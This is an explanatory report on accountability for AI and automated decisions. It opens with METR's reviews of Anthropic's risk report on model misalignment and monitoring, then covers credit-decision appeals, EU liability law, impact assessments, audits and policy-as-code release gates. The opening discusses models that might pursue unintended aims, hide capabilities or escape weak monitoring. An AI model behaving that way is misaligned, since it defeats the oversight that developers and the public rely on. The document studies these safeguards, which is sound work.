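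Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section claims, among other things, that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that serious misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. They did not examine the models or the monitoring systems for this review, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage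 but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could not have reached that conclusion, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see internal documents. Because the low rating rests mainly on the models' limited abilities, it will not carry over to a more capable model.

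In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information might help malicious users or competitors. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

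The first results under closer access appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more confidential material, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which kinds of important evidence were missing. Readers therefore know roughly where they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check it. The October review had no redactions, probably because it drew on much less material that Anthropic wanted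 to keep secret.

In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and pass judgement, but any consequences have to come from others who read its reviews, such as customers, journalists or governments. The arrangement is voluntary, so a developer with more to hide could decline to be reviewed.

### Appealing against a decision

The applicant has a stronger legal position than the readers of a risk report because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights against the bank. If the bank makes a decision with significant effects solely by automated processing, she can state her view, contest the outcome and demand that a person review it. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

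Lenders could once argue that a decision was not "solely" automated because an officer had made the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The bank would now find it hard to argue that officer 17, who confirmed the refusal after four seconds, made the decision.

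In 2025 the court also ruled on the case of an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the credit firm claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the details to the authority or court, which would decide how much to pass on to her. The ruling removes a common excuse for giving no explanation, but customers may still not see everything that the authority or court sees.

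The applicant can complain to the bank and then, in countries that have one, to a financial ombudsman. She can also go to court or to the data protection authority, which can order the bank to correct her data and can impose a fine. Once the high-risk rules of the AI Act apply, she will also be able to complain to the authority that supervises the model, though the Act does not promise her a remedy. Even so, none of these bodies might take up the whole problem. The ombudsman may understand lending but not machine learning, and the data protection authority may have the debt in her file corrected without examining whether the bank set its cut-off sensibly.

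Appeals also help only those who make them. The fault in the credit model described earlier led the bank to wrongly refuse 1,604 people. If 2 per cent of them complained and every complaint succeeded, the bank would correct 32 decisions and leave 1,572 uncorrected. A forum could do much more by ordering the bank to search its event log for everyone affected by the fault and reconsider their applications. EU law also lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of a group, which makes a claim worthwhile when each person has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

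### Compensation and the burden of proof

A corrected decision may come too late for the applicant to buy the house or save the business. She could then seek compensation, but in most legal systems she would have to prove that the bank was at fault, that she suffered a loss and that the fault caused the loss. All three are hard to prove when the bank and vendor hold the evidence.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for some victims of AI to hold developers liable. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a victim only has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage.

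Suppose an AI-controlled heating system overheats and burns down a house. If the owner presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the owner shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

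The owner may receive thousands of pages of technical records and still be unable to prove how the controller went wrong. A further presumption applies if the case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. If she shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

The refused loan applicant gets none of this help. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. These are the harms that credit scoring, hiring software and benefit systems are most likely to cause.

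The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled much of this gap. It would have covered fault-based claims for any harm that national law already compensates, including discrimination. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. Critics thought the directive unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The applicant therefore has to rely on national law and on the GDPR, which lets her claim compensation if the bank broke data protection rules and she can prove that this caused her damage.

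### Whether liability produces records or discourages them

Supporters of liability argue that it makes companies keep records, because a company that can show what its system did can defend itself. Others fear that it discourages record-keeping, because the same records may help the people suing the company. Which effect is stronger depends largely on which side loses in court when evidence is missing.

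Suppose the maker of the heating system faces ten claims of €50,000 each. A defect caused four of the fires, and good records would show which four. Without records, the owners could prove only one of those four cases.

| Rule | Maker pays with good records | Maker pays without records |
|---|---|---|
| The owner must prove the defect | €200,000 (4 claims) | €50,000 (1 claim) |
| The court presumes a defect if evidence is missing | €200,000 (4 claims) | €500,000 (10 claims) |

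Keeping good records costs the maker €150,000 in extra compensation, plus storage, under the first rule, but saves it €300,000 under the second. The Product Liability Directive moves towards the second rule, but requires a company to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so a maker that never recorded anything could argue that it has withheld nothing.

The preamble partly closes this loophole. If another law requires a product to be able to log its operation and the product cannot, the court should presume that it is defective. A logging duty, such as the one in the AI Act, therefore makes the liability rule more effective. Makers can benefit more easily from ignorance when no such duty applies.

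Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems, because an internal test that reveals a defect can become a claimant's best evidence that the company knew about it. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that organisations frequently ask what liability they take on by examining their own systems, and that this is a main reason they hire outsiders to do it. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that fear of liability affects who carries out an audit as well as whether one happens.

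A defence for companies that take reasonable precautions could reduce this fear. The Australian review suggested a criminal offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct after the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. To defend itself, a company would want dated evidence of its tests, the problems they revealed and what it did about them. But if courts accepted a thick file as proof of reasonable steps, companies would have a reason to produce paperwork without making their systems safer. Judges would need expert help to tell whether the paperwork reflected real precautions. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to investigate serious AI incidents.

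## Reviews by people during development

A company that wants to show it took reasonable precautions has to examine its system before release and write down what it found. Software can run many of the tests, but people have to decide whether a risk to loan applicants is acceptable. Four kinds of review record these decisions.

| Review | When it takes place | Document it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Role table | Planning, with updates when staff or suppliers change | Chart of who does each task and who answers for it |
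| Impact assessment | Start of design, and again before release | Completed questionnaire or report, sometimes public |
| Internal audit | Planning to release | Audit report, with a file of evidence |
| Checklist or toolkit | Mostly data collection, training and testing | Completed checklist, test results or meeting notes |

### Who answers for each task

For each task, a RACI chart lists who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted (gives advice beforehand) and informed (hears about it afterwards). The bank's chart for the loan system might look like this.

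| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose data for retraining | Data scientists | Head of data science | Data protection officer, vendor | Head of lending |
| Set the cut-off | Risk analysts | Head of lending | Compliance officer | Loan officers |
| Suspend the model | Duty manager | Head of lending | Data scientists | Vendor, regulator |
| Design the application form | Web team | Head of online banking | Loan officers | Data scientists |
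| Decide how the model reads blank fields | Vendor's engineers | Nobody at the bank | – | – |

The choices in the last two rows together made the model refuse self-employed applicants who left their income blank. A product manager at the vendor may be accountable for how the model treats blanks, but she is accountable to the vendor rather than the bank, and the vendor's chart has no row for the bank's form. Both companies could therefore complete their charts correctly and still leave nobody accountable for how the form and the model work together. The bank could add a row for testing the two together, make one of its own managers accountable for it, and require the vendor by contract to give advice and report changes.

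EU law will help with this in some cases. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2026) specify what a vendor must give a customer that becomes a provider itself, for example by substantially modifying the model: technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A company that sells a general-purpose tool can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn the tool into a high-risk system, but the vendor of a credit model could hardly say that. Providers and their suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. If the bank remains a deployer, neither rule applies to its dealings with the vendor, and it has to rely on the vendor's instructions and its contract.

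A RACI chart also names an actor without naming a forum. The bank's chart makes the head of lending accountable for the cut-off but does not show whom she answers to. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models comes closer to providing a forum. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code has developers assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. People other than those managing a risk therefore also judge how well it is managed. Under the code, developers must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Otherwise, a manager could be named as accountable for a risk without being able to manage it.

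### How Canada scores a system

An algorithmic impact assessment examines whether a system is a good idea, which a role table does not cover. Reisman and colleagues proposed it in 2018, using environmental assessment as a model, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Canada requires one from federal departments that automate administrative decisions. Private banks don't have to complete it, so suppose that a federal agency wants to use the credit model for small-business loans.

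The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, requires the agency to answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The agency's invented answers to the risk questions produce these scores.

| Risk area | Agency's score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 52 |
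| Data | 29 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 90 | 169 |

The agency's raw score is 90 ÷ 169 = 53.3 per cent of the maximum. Scores from 51 to 75 per cent put a system in Level III, "high impact", the second highest of four levels. But if the agency earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, it may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. With 62 points (80.5 per cent), it could deduct 0.15 × 90 = 13.5, which would leave 76.5, or 45.3 per cent of the maximum, and move the system to Level II, "moderate impact". With 61 points (79.2 per cent), it would get no deduction and the system would stay in Level III. That one point changes the agency's duties, because the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement depend on the level.

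The rules also have some odd effects. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so an agency that scored nothing for it could still earn 67 points (87 per cent) and get the deduction. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If the vendor refused to say how it had collected its data, and the missing answers were worth 10 points, the raw score would fall to 80 (47.3 per cent) and the system would drop to Level II without any mitigation. Because the tool adds all the areas together, low scores in other areas can also offset a severe effect on people. The maximum of 52 points for impact, with nothing in the other areas, would come to only 31 per cent, which is Level II.

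The procedure's timing and openness are better. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. It must publish the final result and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, so anyone can look it up. For example, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning system for prioritising work on employment insurance claims received a raw score of 30 under an older version of the questionnaire, which put it in Level I and so required no peer review and no notice to the people affected.

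*AI Governance on the Ground*, a World Privacy Forum review of the Canadian process, notes that each department still answers the questions about its own project. Departments must provide evidence for their answers on request, and a central office oversees compliance. That office may be unable to check much about a purchased system, because trade secrets can limit even the department's own access to it for testing, according to the official guidance.

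### Rights assessments under the AI Act

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so it would cover the bank. The article's text, reproduced in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six things the bank must describe:

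- how it will use the system in its own processes
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the bank will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The bank does not calculate a score, and no result automatically triggers stricter duties. This avoids the arbitrary thresholds of the Canadian method but makes it harder to tell whether an assessment is good enough. The bank must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, but Article 27 does not require it to publish them, consult loan applicants or wait for approval. In similar cases, the bank may rely on an assessment by the vendor. The gap in the role table would then reappear, because the vendor has probably never seen the bank's application form.

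Much will depend on the questionnaire deployers have to fill in. A draft has been open for comment since 16 November 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline. The Commission is also looking for organisations to try the draft on their own systems. If a participating bank can complete the form without finding out what its model does with blank fields, the questions need to be more specific.

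Other methods rate each right separately. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one for EU-funded research projects. It rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and does not average across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). A serious risk of discrimination therefore remains visible however well the project protects privacy. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free desktop program that also rates every affected right separately (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

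### Why an assessment needs a forum

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* compares impact assessments in fields such as the environment, human rights and privacy, and identifies ten components common to all of them. These include "actors and forum", public access, public consultation, the choice of assessors, and harms and redress. It finds that no existing assessment for algorithms deals adequately with all ten, and warns against falling back on self-assessment and narrow technical measurements.

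They also distinguish an impact, which an assessor chooses to measure, from a harm, which happens to a person. In their example, the impact of a hiring algorithm might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. The measured impact can miss the harm. A bank that compares approval rates for men and women might find no difference and conclude that its model is fair, even though the model refuses self-employed people of both sexes. Self-employed applicants could have pointed this out if the bank had let them help decide what to measure.

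An outside forum matters because if the bank selects the impacts, measures them and files the result, nobody can object that it measured the wrong thing. Data & Society adds that companies have strong economic incentives to keep accountability internal, so they are unlikely to create such a forum voluntarily.

Canada's procedure provides part of a forum, since a central office supervises departments and the public can read the results. The market authority under Article 27 could be a stronger forum because it has legal powers over the bank, but those powers will help only if its staff do more than file the forms.

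### Auditing from the inside

An impact assessment records what a team expects. To check those expectations, an organisation can have its own auditors examine the system and the team's work before release. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a five-stage procedure for such audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), borrowing from aviation, medical devices and finance.

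| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the system's purpose and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Collecting documents | Check that the developers' records are complete | Audit checklist, model cards, datasheets |
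| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the organisation's principles and agree on changes | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report |

Auditors list the possible failures using a method called failure modes and effects analysis. They write down each way the system could go wrong, how likely it is and how severe the result would be, and test the worst combinations first. In the credit case, they would learn from interviews with the web team that applicants can leave their income blank. They could then submit pairs of applications identical except that one stated an income of €40,000 and the other left the box empty. If the model refused only the incomplete ones, the mitigation plan might be to make the field compulsory or send those applications to a loan officer.

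Raji and colleagues recommend such interviews because they can reveal decisions that cause problems only when combined, as happened with the blank incomes. But an internal audit normally covers one organisation. The bank's auditors might find the fault, while the vendor's would have no reason to speak to the bank's web team.

The design history file, an idea from medical devices, collects the documents from every stage of development so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. An ombudsman could use it to learn much of what file histories leave out, such as why the team accepted a known risk.

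Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models that companies often withhold from outsiders, and they can act before a system harms anyone. But they share an interest with the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues warn that audits can become reputation management. The procedure lets the organisation decide which systems to audit and how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so a bank could follow all five stages and still allow a large gap.

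Later work has extended this kind of review beyond release. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes naming an owner when a project sets its objectives, requiring formal approval for deployment, and then using monitoring, periodic audits and rules for escalating problems. Organisations can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that an organisation has suitable procedures, which is weaker evidence than a test of the credit model itself.

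In ethics-based auditing, auditors check whether an organisation's conduct matches the principles it has adopted. The researchers Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed a twelve-month audit of this kind at the drug company AstraZeneca. The main difficulties they reported were ordinary management problems: agreeing on common standards across a decentralised company, deciding which systems the audit covered, getting staff to change how they worked, and measuring results. A better method of testing models would have solved few of these problems.

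### Checklists, toolkits and who can object

Checklists are cheaper than audits, and aviation has used them successfully for decades, but people can complete them without thinking. Raji and colleagues suggest avoiding yes/no questions and asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. For example, a checklist could replace "Did you test for fairness?" with "Which applicants leave fields blank, and what happens to them?", which someone would have to investigate to answer.

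In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined a wider set of aids, including software, worksheets and card games for discussion. In 2021 they found 57 candidates and chose 27 that varied in type and seemed to be in use. Technology companies had helped produce 16 of them, and 11 included open-source code. Developers, data scientists and designers were the most common audiences. Only one was aimed at community groups.

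Many of the toolkits described fairness as both a social and a technical problem but mainly supported technical work. They told teams to involve the people a system might affect, yet gave little guidance on how to find those people, what to ask them or how much say to give them. One called for "power-aware" community engagement without explaining how to achieve it. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit was an exception, with questions for community groups to ask policymakers and vendors.

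The toolkits also offered little help to employees whose managers disagreed with them. Wong and colleagues point out that the toolkits often assume data scientists can change important design decisions, although earlier research had found that pressure to ship products quickly discouraged staff from raising concerns. If a data scientist at the bank discovers the problem with blank incomes a week before launch, a toolkit may help her measure it but won't help her delay the launch. The sample was small, in English and chosen for variety, so its counts do not describe all toolkits. The lack of guidance on workplace power is stronger evidence, because it appeared across toolkits of very different kinds.

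Defenders reply that a checklist can start a discussion that would not otherwise happen and give staff standing to object. Madaio himself had earlier helped develop Microsoft's fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. That work suggested that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular procedure and strengthen the position of employees who speak up. At the bank, the data scientist could point to an unanswered question on an official form, and her manager would have to sign the form anyway or postpone the launch.

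The reply is plausible, but it describes only what practitioners hoped for before they used the checklist. It also depends on the checklist being compulsory. If the team may skip it, the data scientist must again rely on her own influence, so an organisation that wants the benefit should require a completed checklist before release.

### Systems that a review changed or stopped

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The city tested the model for bias, found some and adjusted the training data. It then ran a pilot on real applications in 2023, over the objections of a council representing benefit claimants. The model showed a different bias in the pilot, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often than others, and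 the city abandoned the project.

The review stopped a faulty system before full deployment, but it needed measurements from a live pilot to do so. The claimants' council had objected to the whole idea but could not stop the project on its own. Amsterdam was unusually open about this failure, and other organisations may have ended similar projects without telling anyone.

Comparable public cases from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. A company that drops a model after an internal audit has little reason to announce it, so the shortage of cases does not show that reviews seldom work. Raji and colleagues had to illustrate their audit procedure with two invented clients. One client's smile detector for photo booths goes ahead after changes, while the other's tool for predicting child abuse may be stalled or cancelled.

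Canada could produce better evidence with little extra work, because departments already complete the assessment twice. The official guidance tells them to publish only the revised version as the final result. If they also published the version from the design phase, outsiders could see which risks a department had reduced and which answers it had only reworded. They could also count the projects that never reached a second assessment.

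## Automatic checks in the build and release process

A check built into the software that releases a model is harder to skip than a checklist, which employees under pressure to launch can leave blank or fill in without thinking. Many teams already use such software, called a pipeline. When a developer submits a change, the pipeline builds the new version, tests it and, if the tests pass, releases it to customers. Several researchers propose adding checks for accountability, traceability and controllability to these pipelines.

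### What EthicsOps specifies

Tidjon and Khomh made an early proposal of this kind, called EthicsOps, in their 2022 review. They defined it as continuously planning, executing and monitoring ethical principles throughout a project. The name echoes DevOps, in which one team develops and operates software and automates much of the work. They suggested combining EthicsOps with DevSecOps, which adds security checks to DevOps.

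| Stage | What EthicsOps asks for | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Requirements that follow current laws, standards and guidelines; up-to-date internal policies; a diverse team | Who decides when guidelines conflict |
| Execution and delivery | Principles treated as design requirements; results that independent third parties can audit | How to turn a principle into a requirement; what happens if an auditor objects |
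| Operation | Continued monitoring | What to measure, how often, and who responds |

Teams should also use checklists, impact assessments and "key ethics indicators" from planning to delivery. These indicators are measurements based on metrics for ethical principles. Tidjon and Khomh give no example of an indicator and don't say what value would count as failure. The metrics they cite mostly concern fairness, privacy, security, robustness and explainability, and none concerns controllability. A bank that adopted EthicsOps would know to keep checking its credit model, but not which result should stop a release.

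### From a legal duty to a check that runs

Policy-as-code supplies some of the missing detail. A team writes its rules in a form that a program, called a policy engine, can apply. The engine checks facts about a proposed change against the rules and returns a result such as "allow", "warn" or "deny". *An Empirical Study of Policy as Code Adoption, Purpose, and Maintenance* (Opdebeeck, Alfadel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that trusts only programs from its internal store. When someone tries to install a program on the company's servers, the engine reads the address the program came from. If the address belongs to another store, the engine blocks the installation and reports the reason. Teams keep the rules in separate files from the software being governed, so a compliance officer can find the rules and see who changed them.

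Nweke and Yeng (2026), whose work Nirujan and colleagues review, connect such rules to the law through a four-part chain: a legal obligation, a control, an executable check and evidence. They designed the chain for identity systems that use AI. It might look like this for two of the bank's future duties under the EU's AI Act.

| Link | Logging | Stopping a faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The system must be able to record events automatically (Article 12) | Overseers must be able to intervene and halt the system safely (Article 14) |
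| Control | Every decision creates a log entry with the inputs, model version and score | Staff can return to the previous version within 15 minutes |
| Executable check | The pipeline submits an invented application and looks for its entry | The pipeline restores the previous version on a test server and times it |
| Evidence | A dated result with the fingerprint of the release | A dated report with the version restored and the time taken |

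An auditor can trace Article 12 to the latest test result, or trace a failed test to the duty it affects. The pipeline can block the release if it cannot find or verify the evidence. It can also export the results in OSCAL, a standard format for records of security controls, so a regulator's software could read them.

The first step, from a legal article's wording to a concrete obligation, is the weakest. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, describes a similar path from a legal article to a running check, and notes that this step is a matter of interpretation, which legal scholars dispute. Article 12, for example, does not list what a credit model must log. One bank's lawyers might decide that the time and the score are enough. The bank's check would then pass every day, but an ombudsman still could not find out that a repaid debt of €9,400 had caused a refusal.

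Language models can speed up drafting rules for automatic checks. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes software that uses these models to extract rules from policy documents, checks the rules for logical consistency, and marks which ones are testable. This could save a compliance team weeks of work, but a regulator or court may still interpret the law differently.

### A release rule for the credit model

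The bank could combine its checks into one rule, which its pipeline would apply to every new version of the model.

```
release = DENY

if   signature_is_valid(lineage)
and  log_contains(test_application)
and  restore_test = PASSED
and  approver is in AUTHORISED_PEOPLE
then release = ALLOW
```

The rule blocks a release unless all four checks return yes, which engineers call "failing closed". If the server that stores the log is down on the evening of a release, for example, the second check returns neither yes nor no, and the rule blocks the release. A rule that fails open would block the release only after a definite no. It would install the model, and the bank could make 2,000 decisions the next day without recording any of them. Butt and colleagues (2026), in another study that Nirujan's team reviewed, propose failing closed at every stage from data preparation to operation.

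It is easy to write a rule that fails open by accident. The internal-store rule gives a reason to refuse an installation, and a rule written this way allows anything its author did not think of.

Failing closed can also do harm. If the current model wrongly refuses 100 people a day and the blocked release contains the correction, a two-day server failure means another 200 wrongful refusals. The bank therefore needs an emergency route, such as a one-day waiver signed by a named manager and kept in the log. The bank should also count the waivers, because a gate that staff bypass every week provides little control.

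The rule has a further gap. In an earlier example, the head of lending approved a release on Tuesday and an engineer raised the cut-off on Wednesday. All four checks would still pass, because an authorised person did approve something. One more condition closes the gap:

```
and  approval.fingerprint = fingerprint(model, settings, cut-off)
```

Changing the cut-off changes the fingerprint, so the pipeline would block the release until the head of lending approved the new version. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) points out that policy engines work well for controlling access but have no built-in way to represent claims about where an AI decision came from. To enforce this condition, the bank would need another program to collect the approval, the test results and the lineage and match them to one another before the engine could compare them.

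### What the rule catches and what it misses

Each condition captures part of a principle.

| Condition | Principle | What a pass shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed lineage | Traceability | The record comes from whoever holds the key, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the record is complete, and why the team chose this data |
| Test entry in the log | Traceability | Logging worked at the time of release | Whether it still works next month, and whether officers give real reasons |
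| Restore test | Controllability | The previous version runs | Whether anyone will notice a fault, and whether the old version shares it |
| Authorised approver | Accountability | A named person accepted the release | Whether she thought about it, and who can question her |

The rule helps most with traceability, because much of traceability consists of records that a program can inspect. For controllability, it covers the technical means of intervention, but the model that misread blank incomes would still have passed the restore test.

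The rule helps least with accountability, because software can verify that an approval exists but not that the approver thought about it. The bank could require a minimum reading time, but the head of lending could leave the page open without reading it.

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, propose a more ambitious design, in which a central layer of software applies machine-readable policies to every component of an AI system and lets authorised people override critical decisions. They note earlier research in which human oversight often failed in practice, and reply that their framework mandates "human governance as a computational property enforced at runtime". A program can be made to wait until a person responds, but the earlier failures included people who responded without looking closely,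 and requiring a response does not make them look more closely.

Like a role table, the rule names an actor but provides no forum. The bank could add a condition that every refusal letter explain how to contest the decision. A program could check that the explanation is there and that the web address works, but not whether the person who handles the complaint has the authority to change the outcome.

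### Stricter gates for riskier systems

Eraganeni (2026), another study in the review by Nirujan and colleagues, adjusts the gate to the risk. High-risk models must pass fairness tests and explainability checks and get a person's approval, while low-risk models go through a lighter process. If a bank used the same gate for a credit model and a program that sorts office mail, it would be either too strict for the mail program or too lax for the credit model.

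Someone still has to assign the risk level, and the team that wants to release the model has a reason to choose a low one. In Canada's impact assessment, a single point can move a system from "high impact" to "moderate impact". The bank could have its compliance department set the level and have the pipeline read it from a file that developers cannot edit. Nirujan's team also found little guidance on which controls a project should have to meet as it matures.

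Gates for language models are also unreliable because the same model can pass a test one day and fail it the next. Suppose the bank's mortgage assistant gives harmful advice in 2 per cent of conversations, and the gate blocks the release if any of 50 test conversations goes wrong. The assistant will pass 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If developers may run the test up to three times and keep the best result, it will pass 74 per cent of the time. The pipeline should therefore record every attempt, and developers should have to change the assistant after a failure before they can run the test again.

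Many teams also use a second language model to judge the answers. Nirujan's team reports that Bena and colleagues (2026) showed that such a judge can reach a different verdict when only the order of the examples in its instructions changes. The judge's provider may also update it without notice. A bank that relies on one should lock the judge's version, keep its instructions with the other release records and periodically compare its verdicts with those of people.

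### Assurance cases and the braking system

An assurance case is meant to show why the checks a system has passed are enough to conclude that it is safe. A list of those checks alone does not show this, so the case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and test results at the bottom.

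Borg and colleagues (2023) wrote such a case for SMIRK, the pedestrian detector for emergency braking. A much simplified version of the argument might look like this.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The detector is safe enough for the conditions it was designed for |
| First supporting claim | It reliably recognises pedestrians in images like those used in testing |
| Evidence | Detection rates on test images |
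| Second supporting claim | It does not influence the brakes when an image is unlike those |
| Evidence | Tests of the monitor that looks for unfamiliar images |

The second supporting claim is necessary because good test results are weak evidence of how the detector will handle unfamiliar scenes. If engineers found that the monitor missed certain unfamiliar images, a reader could see at once which claim had lost its support, even though the detection rates had not changed. The argument also links a control that works while the car is moving to a claim assessed before release.

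The bank could write a similar case for the claim that its model does not refuse people because of how they filled in the form. The case would need evidence about blank fields, and someone drafting it might notice that there was none. A pipeline can check that every claim in the tree has a test result attached and that each result is recent. A sceptical reader has to judge whether the results justify the claim, and a persuasive diagram can make a weak argument hard to spot.

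Assurance cases also go out of date. Zeller and colleagues (2024) in railways and Ayyildiz and colleagues (2025) in aviation propose linking them to monitoring, so that a change in operating conditions triggers a new safety evaluation. For the bank, the trigger could be a redesigned application form. The vendor would not learn of the redesign unless its contract required the bank to report it.

### A layered architecture for accountability

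The designs so far deal with one release or one claim at a time. *LAAF*, a review published in August 2026, tries to fit such mechanisms into a single structure for applications built on language models. It draws on 122 studies, selected from 4,512 records, and on 12 regulations and standards. The structure has four layers, and traceability, clear roles and continuous monitoring apply to all of them.

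| Layer | What it could cover in the mortgage assistant |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Where the model and the documents it consults came from |
| Application logic | Instructions, thresholds and connections to other programs |
| Human oversight | Who reviews doubtful answers, and with what authority |
| Governance and redress | Who answers for bad advice, and how customers get it corrected |

One of the review's examples shows why a threshold belongs in such a structure. A clinical assistant gives an answer containing four claims, three of which are supported by the medical guideline it consulted, so the answer scores 0.75. With a threshold of 0.85, the system sends the answer to a person for review, but with a threshold of 0.70, the doctor would receive it unreviewed, including the unsupported claim. *LAAF* treats the choice of threshold as an accountability decision and requires a record of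 the reasons for it, whereas many pipelines would only have the number in a settings file.

Release gates suit the first two layers best because these consist largely of files and settings. They can cover part of the third layer by requiring a named reviewer. The fourth consists mostly of relations between people and institutions, so an organisation could automate the first two layers thoroughly and still leave a customer who received bad advice with nowhere to complain.

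*LAAF* describes itself as a synthesis of existing evidence and acknowledges, in effect, that it has not been validated. Nobody has yet shown that organisations that adopt its four layers handle harm better. It also treats the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems as having applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed them, so its account of what the law now requires is out of date.

### How often projects use such checks

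Policy-as-code is well established in other parts of software engineering. Opdebeeck and colleagues found 10,560 policy files in 499 open-source repositories, after removing abandoned, personal and demonstration projects. They sorted a sample into 12 categories. Cloud services, virtual machines and containers, and security accounted for 77 per cent of the policies they could classify. No category dealt with AI models, which the team mentions as a possible area for new tools.

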